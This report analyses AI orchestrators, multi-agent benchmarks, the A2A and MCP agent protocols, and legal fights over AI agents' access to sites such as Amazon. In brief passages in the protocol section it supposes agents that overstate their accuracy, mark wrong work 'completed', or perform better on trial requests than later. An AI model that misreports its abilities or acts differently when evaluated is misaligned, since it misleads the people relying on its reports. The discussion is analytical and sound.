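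If this is right, keeping a system out of a rival's hands doesn't stop the rival from matching its scores, so a modest lead in ability would be less secure than it looks. A dominant system that an outside system had refused to serve might also get similar results by combining others. But Fugu-Ultra's workers were among the best models available, so the claim is about closing a small gap. It gives little reason to think that much weaker models could do the same together.

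The claim also leaves out how much work went into each answer. A five-step plan can involve far more than five calls, because each worker can use tools any number of times. The June version of Fugu-Ultra was listed at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but a customer can't tell from those prices how many tokens a task will take. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) calls the extra token use an open question.

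The Decoder collected mixed reports from the first users. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra very slow, at 30 minutes for a typical coding test, and thought its results were worse than Fable's. Another user had it build a copy of the game Crossy Road. It took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, compared with 79 minutes and $37.85 for Opus 4.8, but the user preferred Opus's version. Several people rated Fugu-Ultra highly for reviewing code. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that systems with equal test scores can differ in ways users care about.

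The comparison is also out of date. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) dates the next version to 11 September. Beating Fable 5 in July is not evidence that an orchestrator can match December's leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, unless the models it directs have improved as much as the leading ones have.

### A small orchestrator with stronger workers

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives better figures on cost. It describes Orchestrator-8B, a model with only 8 billion weights that was trained to direct much larger ones. In each of up to 50 turns, the model reasons about the task, calls one tool and reads the reply. The tools include web search, a program that runs code, specialist models for mathematics and programming, and general models such as GPT-5. Another language model writes a description of each of these specialist and general models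 after seeing how it did on ten sample tasks.

During training, the orchestrator received no reward if it failed the task, however little it spent. If it succeeded, the reward also depended on cost, time and the user's preferences, such as avoiding a particular tool. Su and colleagues varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the orchestrator couldn't succeed by always calling the same worker.

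Su and colleagues compared Orchestrator-8B with GPT-5, which had the same basic tools but no other models to call. Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 35.1% for GPT-5, and 76.3% against 74.0% on FRAMES, a test of factual research. Averaged over these two tests, it cost 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes per question, while GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents and took 19.8 minutes. On τ²-Bench, a test of using software tools to help customers, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2% against 77.7% while calling GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. Its lead on this test is less certain, because OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, a result that Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

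The trained orchestrator's cost advantage is more impressive than its small lead in accuracy, and it depends on the training. Without that training, the base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with the same workers, at 27.6 cents a question. It kept calling GPT-5. Being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at choosing which other model should do it. GPT-5 scored 35.1% alone but 21.2% as an orchestrator, because it mostly delegated to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

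### When adding agents hurts

Comparisons like these don't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of extra computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and teams the same total budget, tools and prompts. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure across six benchmarks. Some teams had a central orchestrator, some debated as equals, some combined the two, and in others the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs.

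The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, replacing a single agent with a team led by an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third examined its operations. On PlanCraft, which requires making objects in the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before, and the team wasted effort having one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that all of them could already see. Averaged over all the benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

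Coordination takes up a growing share of the work as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, *T*, to the number of agents, *n*:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. With a fixed budget, each agent then has less left for reasoning about its own part. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five under an orchestrator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents when building web applications, but total token use kept rising as agents were added.

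Teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, which may be the most important result for a dominant system. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, where single agents averaged 52.2%, all four kinds of team did worse. A system far ahead of the others would be above 45% on many tasks and would gain little by organizing a team for them. But the threshold is only a rough guide. On a test of office work, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, and teams that debated still did 5.6% better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet teams with an orchestrator did 19% worse.

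Fugu-Ultra also seems to break the rule, since it scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than a worker that already scored 69.2%. Possible reasons are that it had no fixed budget, had learned to coordinate through training, and used workers from different companies. Kim and colleagues mostly used copies of one model with fixed prompts. Nobody has compared Fugu-Ultra with its best worker using the same amount of compute, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from orchestration itself.

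### Choosing the pool

Real systems often perform worse when models are added to the pool, although a perfect router could only gain from a larger one. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models on difficult science questions. They chose pools of different sizes by accuracy, diversity of answers and other methods, and combined each pool with a router, a majority vote or a judge (another model that picked the best answer). Adding models nearly always hurt performance relative to the best model in the pool, and most pools did worse than that model alone.

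Each wrong answer from a weak model is another that the judge might pick. This helps explain why diversity so often hurt, even though combining models that make different errors is valuable in theory. The pools that did best relative to their strongest model usually came from a single model family, and even their gains were mostly small.

Asking one good model repeatedly worked better than combining different models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model was right 29.4% of the time with one answer. Taking five answers and voting raised the best score to 32.2%, and having a judge choose among them raised it to 36.5%. A mixed team should be expected to beat this simple alternative, which Sakana AI's benchmark table doesn't include. However, Marjanović and colleagues only combined complete answers to the same question, without tools, so their result is weaker evidence about teams that divide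 a job into parts.

Labels are a poor guide when choosing specialist models. Marjanović and colleagues compared a general Llama model with two related models trained further on physics and chemistry, and the general model did better even in those subjects. The freight planner should therefore test a model sold for customs work before assuming it is better at customs codes.

The directing system should also test the workers together. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, studied a two-part system in which a planner passes questions to a solver that can search for information. They tried all 81 pairings of nine models. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, was the worst planner. Accuracy was 31.71% with Opus in both roles and 74.27% with the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver. As planner, Opus often answered from memory instead of passing the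 question on, so the solver couldn't use its search tools. Testing each model alone would not have revealed this problem, though clearer instructions might have fixed it.

The number of possible teams grows quickly. Nine models in five roles allow 59,049 combinations, too many to test one by one. Hua and colleagues used search methods that drop unpromising combinations early, and one method found combinations with nearly the best accuracy using 62% to 76% fewer tests than trying them all. The savings can exceed the cost of the search, since combinations with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of 13 to 32.

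### Can an orchestrator be dominant if its workers are stronger?

It is hard to say whether Orchestrator-8B counts as dominant. The model it was built from answers only 3.2% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly without tools, but Orchestrator-8B and its workers together outscored GPT-5, the strongest of those workers. If dominance means a lead in ability, the answer depends on whether the orchestrator is measured alone or with its workers.

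Most of the system's ability comes from the workers. When Su and colleagues replaced them with models that the orchestrator had not seen in training, its score on the exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%. It still beat every other orchestrator they tried with the new set, so it was skilled at directing, but that skill could not make up for the missing models. The companies that run the workers could therefore take away much of the system's ability by refusing to serve it. Sakana AI addresses this risk by making Fugu's pool of workers swappable, which protects it if one supplier leaves but not if all the strongest ones do.

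A weak orchestrator could still have market power if most customers had no practical way to avoid it, as might happen with a mediocre assistant built into every phone. Fugu has no such power today because anyone who wants GPT-5.5 can buy it directly from OpenAI.

A system that is dominant in ability may not be the best one to give the orders. On a web research test, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, in all three companies' model families. Teams with strong models in both roles usually did better still. The freight planner might therefore make better use of its ability by doing the hardest parts of the job itself and letting a small model trained for the purpose divide and assign the work.

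## Shared protocols between agents from different makers

Fugu and Orchestrator-8B direct a small pool of models that their makers chose and connected in advance. A dominant system working with thousands of outside systems, many of them unfamiliar, would need an easier way to connect. If 20 companies each had a planning agent that had to work with one agent at each of 50 ports, linking every pair separately would take 1,000 integrations. With an agent protocol, a published set of message formats and rules, each of the 70 agents would only have to support the protocol once.

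Google released one such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol's designers treated the other agent as opaque. The client, the agent that asks for work, gets a description of the other agent, a task ID and progress reports, but it cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. A2A therefore needs only black-box access.

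### One exchange under A2A

Suppose the freight planner needs to find out when a ship will finish unloading at a port it has never used. It would follow these steps under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

The planner first reads the port agent's card, a file called agent-card.json at a fixed location on the port's website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills with example requests, the kinds of data it accepts, and the addresses where it takes messages. If the skills include forecasting unloading times, the planner can go ahead. The card may list several addresses in the port's order of preference, with different message formats and protocol versions, and the planner uses the first one it supports.

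The card also lists the ways the planner can prove who it is, such as an API key or a login through another company. A2A has no step for getting the key, so the planner's owner might have to register with the port authority or sign a contract. The planner then sends the key with every request, and the port's server must check it each time. The planner can also check the server's security certificate, as a web browser does. Once the server has verified the planner, the port's agent may provide a longer card with skills that it doesn't advertise to the public.

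Next the planner sends a message containing any mix of text, files and structured data. The port's agent can answer a simple question straight away or open a task with its own ID. By default, the planner's call then stays open until the task ends or needs something from the planner. For a long job, the planner can request an immediate receipt instead. It can follow progress by checking back, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the port's agent an address to notify.

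The task moves from "submitted" to "working". If the port's agent then finds that it needs the number of refrigerated containers to make a forecast, it changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches a question. The planner answers in a new message with the same task ID. If the port's agent needs access to the shipping line's customs records, it can use a similar state to pause the task until somebody grants that access. The credential should normally go straight to the port's agent, because passing it along a chain of agents could expose it to every agent in the chain.

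Finally, the port's agent returns the forecast as an "artifact", the protocol's term for the product of a task, and marks the task "completed". Results belong in artifacts rather than in messages because a client that loses its connection may miss some messages. A further question about the forecast would start a new task, although the planner can label both tasks as parts of one conversation. A task can also end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and the port's agent may reject a task even after starting work on it.

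### How MCP differs

While preparing the forecast, the port's agent might have needed each crane's position. It could have requested this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, and the agent calls a tool by name with the inputs that tool requires. One tool might take a crane's number and return its position. Under MCP the agent chooses the exact operation, whereas under A2A it describes the result it needs and the other agent decides how to produce it.

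The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. If a tool needs confirmation partway through, the server returns its questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. An optional extension handles long-running tasks, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

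These features bring MCP closer to A2A, and a company can offer a whole AI agent as an MCP tool. The freight planner could reach the port's forecasting agent that way, though the port would have to present the agent's work as a named tool with defined inputs.

### Earlier agent languages and shared meaning

Handing work from one program to another is a much older idea. In the Contract Net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, a program called the manager announces a task to the others. The announcement describes the task and states which programs may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Suitable programs send bids, the manager picks among them, and the winner reports back with the result. The winner can also split up its task and announce the pieces itself. In A2A, the planner chooses from standing descriptions on cards, without bidding, so it has to send a separate request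 to find out, say, how busy a port's agent is today.

Later work focused on the messages. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from the early 1990s, labelled each message with its purpose, such as "ask-one" for a question that needs a single answer. The idea came from speech act theory, the study of how people use speech to perform acts such as promising and requesting. The Open Agent Architecture, a late-1990s project at the research institute SRI International, put a central server between the agents. The server held a list of tasks, and agents carried out the ones that matched their abilities.

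The most ambitious effort was the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Swiss non-profit founded in 1996, whose members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun and Fujitsu. It published standards for the platforms agents run on and for a common language, FIPA-ACL. Several agent platforms adopted the language, but FIPA never got the commercial support it had hoped for. It dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the IEEE, an engineering association, took its place.

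Few companies adopted FIPA-ACL, probably in large part because of the work involved. It standardized message types, such as "inform" or "request", but two agents also needed a shared ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "berth" and "unloaded" and how they relate. A company that only wanted to exchange data with a few partners could publish a web API and let the partners' programmers read the documentation. There were also few commercial agents to connect. FIPA also defined some messages by the sender's state of mind. An agent that sent an "inform" message had to believe its content, which no outsider could check in another company's program.

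Language models remove much of the need for a formal vocabulary, because a model can read a skill description or an API's documentation much as a programmer would. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol, which the standards body Ecma International published in December 2025, relies on this ability. Each agent uses a generative model to translate incoming text or images into its own internal terms, so the two sides don't have to agree on an ontology first.

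The agents can still misunderstand each other. The port's agent might count a ship as unloaded when the last container leaves the deck, while the planner needs the time when trucks can collect the containers, perhaps several hours later. The planner could attach a schema to its request, listing the fields it wants and their data types. A schema would catch a missing date, but a field called "unloaded_at" is still ambiguous unless somebody defines it. Where mistakes are expensive, the two sides still have to agree on some definitions, which FIPA's users found burdensome.

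### What A2A supplies and what it leaves open

| | What A2A provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A card in a fixed place, with skills and addresses | Whether the description of each skill is accurate |
| Format | Common message types, task states and error codes | What the words in a message mean |
| Identity | Credentials, certificates and optional signatures on cards | Whether the organization behind the agent deserves trust |
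| Competence | Only the agent's own description | How often its answers are right |
| Honesty | Nothing | Whether a "completed" task is really complete |
| Common goals | Nothing | Whose interests the agent serves |
| Duty to answer | Rules for reporting errors and refusals | Whether the agent accepts any given task |

Suppose the port's card states that its unloading forecasts are accurate to within two hours 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. The planner finds the card and confirms its digital signature, which shows that the port authority published it and that nobody has altered it since. This check matters because an attacker who substituted a card could redirect requests or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks, as the documentation of AG2, a toolkit for building agents, points out. But the signature doesn't show that the port authority's own claims are accurate. The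 planner could send its request and get back a correctly formatted forecast that is wrong by nine hours, in a task marked "completed", without either side breaking A2A's rules.

False claims about technical features are easier to catch than false claims about skills. If the card lists live updates and the agent can't send them, the planner finds out on the first attempt. Skills are less precisely defined. The A2A Protocol specification calls them "largely a descriptive concept", and Ghumare describes the example requests on a card as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

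Competition makes the problem worse because agents from competing companies can gain from exaggerating their abilities. If ten customs brokers' agents are all right 80% of the time but one claims 95%, a planner that chooses by the accuracy listed on their cards will always pick the one that exaggerates. The programs in Smith's Contract Net had nothing to gain from exaggerating because they worked towards a common goal.

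The planner therefore has to collect its own evidence. It could request forecasts for the next 20 ships due at the port, without relying on them, and use the agent only if at least 18 turn out to be accurate. Past ships would not test the port's agent, because it could look up when they finished. If the errors are independent, an agent that is right 95% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing, and one that is right 70% of the time has about a 4% chance. These probabilities would not hold if a storm delayed every ship, or if the agent took more care over trial requests than over later ones.

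Even an accurate agent may be an unreliable partner. It can reject a task without giving a reason, limit how many requests it takes, or fail to stop a task when the planner asks. If the planner asks about a task it can't access, the specification recommends that the server not reveal whether the task exists. This protects other clients' privacy, but it can leave the planner unable to tell a mistake from a refusal.

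### Who governs the protocols, and who uses them

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. AWS, Microsoft, Salesforce and several other companies joined as founding organizations, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A two months later. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. It had 305 member organizations by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

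Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's partners, some of them direct competitors, would stay together only if no single participant controlled its governance. This is plausible, though the foundation has an obvious interest in saying so. Neutral ownership doesn't settle who makes the technical decisions. For MCP, a group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals go into each of the two releases now planned per year, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Anyone can bring an idea to a working group, but a company that employs a maintainer presumably has more influence than one that doesn't.

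Most adoption figures measure interest more than use. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 organizations supporting A2A in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) puts actual use much lower, at 5 of 22 AI firms. Both figures could be right, since an organization can support a standard without running any agents on it.

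MCP's numbers are larger, with close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. But automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller. Query data from Honeycomb.io, which sells tools for monitoring software, is a better sign of real use. One of the company's directors reports in the Model Context Protocol announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

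Some of A2A's most visible uses are on phones. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers through A2A, so users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

Official standards are at an earlier stage, apart from Ecma's. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers how agents find tools and one another. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the Task Force has not adopted this one as a standard. Industry may not have settled on its protocols either. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are forming a consortium to make agents interoperable, according to iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable*. The consortium could build on A2A and MCP or compete with them.

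### Could control of a protocol or registry make a system dominant?

Writing an open protocol gives its maintainers limited power. Anyone can build an agent that uses A2A without asking them, and messages travel between agents without passing through the foundation. The maintainers can still cause disruption by changing the rules. When MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, moved its A2A product from version 0.3 to 1.0 in August, its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) called this a breaking change, meaning that existing set-ups might stop working. But an agent's card can offer both versions, and MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature.

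A company whose agents everyone needs could exert more influence over other makers by extending the protocol. An agent's A2A card can mark an extension as required, and a client that doesn't support it gets an error. Suppose the owner of a dominant system ran the only agent that could book space on most container ships. It could require an extension of its own design and change it at will, and other makers would have to adapt their agents. The extension would only be a way of using the power the company already had from controlling bookings.

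A registry, which is a catalogue of cards that agents search by ability, could give its operator power. KodeKloud, which runs technical courses, compares it to an app store. The planner doesn't need a registry to reach a port whose website it knows, but it may need one to find a customs broker in a country where it has never done business. *AI Agent Discovery* describes agents making such searches in the middle of a task. If one registry handled most of these searches, its operator could put its own agents first, charge for listings or leave out a competitor's agent, which would still work but which few clients would find.

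Software can search several registries with almost no extra effort, which should limit this power. An agent would have little reason to use only one registry unless its maker or the device it runs on required it to. Control of the device may therefore matter more than control of a registry. An open protocol makes it easier for app makers to connect to Celia, but Huawei presumably still decides how Celia chooses among apps that could do the same job.

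Gateways, which route and filter agents' traffic, could also become a point of control. Each MCP request sent over the web now has the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can block or count calls without reading the rest of the request. This helps a company supervise its own agents, but if one operator's gateways carried most agents' traffic, that operator could see who used which tools and cut any of them off. No company appears to have that control today, as only a minority of AI firms use A2A.

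A very capable system might not need a shared protocol. It could read the port's API documentation and write the connecting code itself, or use the port's website, so controlling the protocol would be a weak way to shut it out. Withholding credentials would work better, because the port's server can reject even a correctly written request that lacks a valid key. Under A2A, the port authority decides whether to issue a key, unless the law requires it to.

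## Who can grant or refuse access

Suppose the port authority has refused the freight planner a key, but a shipping line with an account on the port's website lends the planner its password. The password gives the planner the technical ability to reach the port's system, and the planner has permission from the shipping line, a user of that system. But it doesn't have permission from the port authority, which operates the system and may not want automated visitors.

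Any one of these kinds of access can exist without the others. The port authority might approve the planner on a day when a fault keeps everyone out, or approve it in general while no shipping line will share an account. The hardest disputes arise when the user agrees and the operator refuses. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled on one such dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet web browser.

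### Amazon's refusal and Perplexity's way in

Perplexity's Comet works like any other browser except for an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Perplexity went ahead and chose not to identify the Assistant in Comet's user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request. Identifying the agent there would have let Amazon block it.

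According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. The letter also cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or message for an agent to follow. Amazon argued that it couldn't manage such risks while Comet evaded identification. Four days later, it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

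On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, against Perplexity. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. On this view, Amazon's refusal outweighed the users' consent. But the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

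### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 4 August depended on which computer contacts which. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant then sends a screenshot and the user's instructions to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back directions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

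To win under the Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges thought Amazon would probably fail to show access, because Perplexity's own computers had not entered Amazon's. They relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court took access to mean entering a computer system or part of one.

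The judges also rejected the argument that Perplexity had gained access by using the Assistant as its tool. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers people and companies but not software. The judges therefore had to identify who was using the Assistant, and they decided it was the shopper. California's law defines access more broadly, but Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

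The most debatable step is treating the shopper, rather than Perplexity, as the one who gains access. A shopper might type only "order the cheapest AA batteries" and leave Perplexity's servers to choose every click. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" (quoted by Stockopedia), and that Perplexity then enters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, notes that the judges did not think sending instructions gave Perplexity enough control to count as access.

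The judges also read the Act narrowly because it creates crimes as well as grounds for a lawsuit, and under the "rule of lenity" courts resolve ambiguities in such laws against liability. If Perplexity's access had been illegal, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who use a shopping assistant. This is a good reason to read a hacking law narrowly, but it has little to do with who was controlling the browser.

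Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. It argued that the Assistant might give customers a worse shopping experience, but the judges expected users to blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. According to SCC Online, the judges also found only limited evidence of a security risk. They thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The judges didn't decide whether a user's permission overrides an operator's refusal. They found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't need to ask whose permission it required. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, notes in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that a footnote in the ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access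 through its terms of service for users. The judges were also assessing only Amazon's chances of winning, based on the evidence so far.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and points to Perplexity's own servers as evidence. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted Amazon's, the ruling will lose its main factual basis.

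### An agent on its maker's own servers

A dominant system would probably run in its maker's data centre rather than on a customer's laptop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) both warn that the court might have ruled differently if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly or if the Assistant had been more autonomous. Earlier CFAA cases give some idea of how the ruling might have differed.

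| Case | Computer that contacted the website | What it did there | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | The company's own | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Company liable |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | The company's own | Copied public profiles | Probably no violation |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | The user's | Passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user | No access by the company |
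| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | The user's | Browsed and shopped in users' accounts | Probably no access by the company |

Suppose the planner, running on its maker's servers, uses the shipping line's password after the port authority has written to the maker forbidding this. The closest case is *Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let a website's operator revoke a company's access in that case, even though users had willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter counted as unauthorized access. The planner's maker would therefore probably be breaking the law, at least if the port were in the western US. Reading berth times that the port publishes to everyone would be safer, because the court treated the collection of public data differently in *hiQ*.

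If the shipping line had built the planner and ran it on its own machines, the company would be both user and maker. It could not blame anyone else for the access, and the only question would be what the port authority had allowed it to do.

Meta's assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently found a way to detect Muse anyway, so an agent can't count on getting in by staying anonymous.

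Meta could argue that each user controls the virtual machine much as if they had rented a computer. A court accepted a similar argument in *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a service that recorded television programmes on the company's machines. It held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In the comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman cites this case and one that supports the opposite conclusion, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which, as Goldman understands it, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped to relay their requests. Goldman thinks the Perplexity ruling will lead courts to examine how much an agent's maker does for its users, and that the maker becomes responsible if it does too much, though nobody yet knows how much that is.

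Operators can also use contract law. Amazon's popup for Muse users refers to the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". The more firmly courts treat the user as the one accessing the site, the more exposed that user may be to a claim for breaking those conditions. Contract claims can be effective against companies too. hiQ did well under the hacking law, but a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

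### Terms, bans and cut-offs

It is hard to close a public website to just one kind of visitor. Amazon has listed two of OpenAI's bots in its robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask bots to stay away from certain pages. But the file isn't legally binding and a bot can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. A company that sells an AI model through an API has much more control, because every request carries a customer's key, which the company can cancel at any time.

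Sellers set the terms for who may have an API key and what they may do with it. Since 2023 OpenAI has forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, which rules out distillation for that purpose, and Anthropic has a similar rule. These rules could cause problems for a dominant system even if it bought answers only to plan freight. If its maker later trained the next version on records of that work, the answers would have helped to develop a competing model.

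Some bans depend on where the customer is or who owns it. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by companies from places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. It said that companies from those places had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. A rule about ownership is harder to get around than a rule about location, but to enforce it Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers.

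A customer can also lose access because of who is expected to buy it. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with a few days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude in the product with their own keys, so Anthropic was willing to serve them but not Windsurf itself. Amazon's position is almost the reverse, since it tells users they may not bring the agent at all.

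Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools. It said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests and standard comparisons of models' abilities. A dominant system might similarly be allowed to test a rival's model but not to use it for other work.

### Models that outsiders cannot reach at all

If a company keeps a model in-house, no password or contract will give outsiders access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models. On 5 December 2026 they announced that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies are also keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't learn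 from the models' most important results.

Restricted access can also make a dominant system hard to recognize. The rankings that show Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level cover only models that outsiders can test. If one company had a far better model that only its staff could use, the rankings would not include it, and rivals might learn of it only when the company chose to announce a result.

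A company that keeps a model in-house gives up the revenue from selling it and the experience of seeing customers use it. When a model can find flaws in widely used cryptography, the danger of misuse is an obvious reason to keep it in-house. But doing so also protects the company's lead over competitors, and outsiders who can't examine the model have little way of telling which motive matters more.

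### Access by agreement

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal under which Apple will base its own foundation models (the general models behind its AI features) on Google's Gemini. This gives Apple much more access than an API key would. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. During the negotiations, Bloomberg reported a price of about $1 billion a year.

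The arrangement gives Apple one form of direct access, which is control over where the model runs. Google can immediately cut off an ordinary customer by canceling its key. It would presumably find it harder to switch off a model already running on Apple's machines, and it doesn't see what Apple's users ask. So a company that can't get into another company's system on its own may be able to buy some of that access.

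Apple wanted Google's stronger models, and Google wanted to reach the more than two billion devices for which Apple chooses the built-in assistant. A dominant system that led in ability might make a similar bargain, offering its abilities in exchange for access to customers. The bargain would be much harder to make if the company that controlled the devices had a good model of its own and preferred to keep the rival out.

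### When the law can require access

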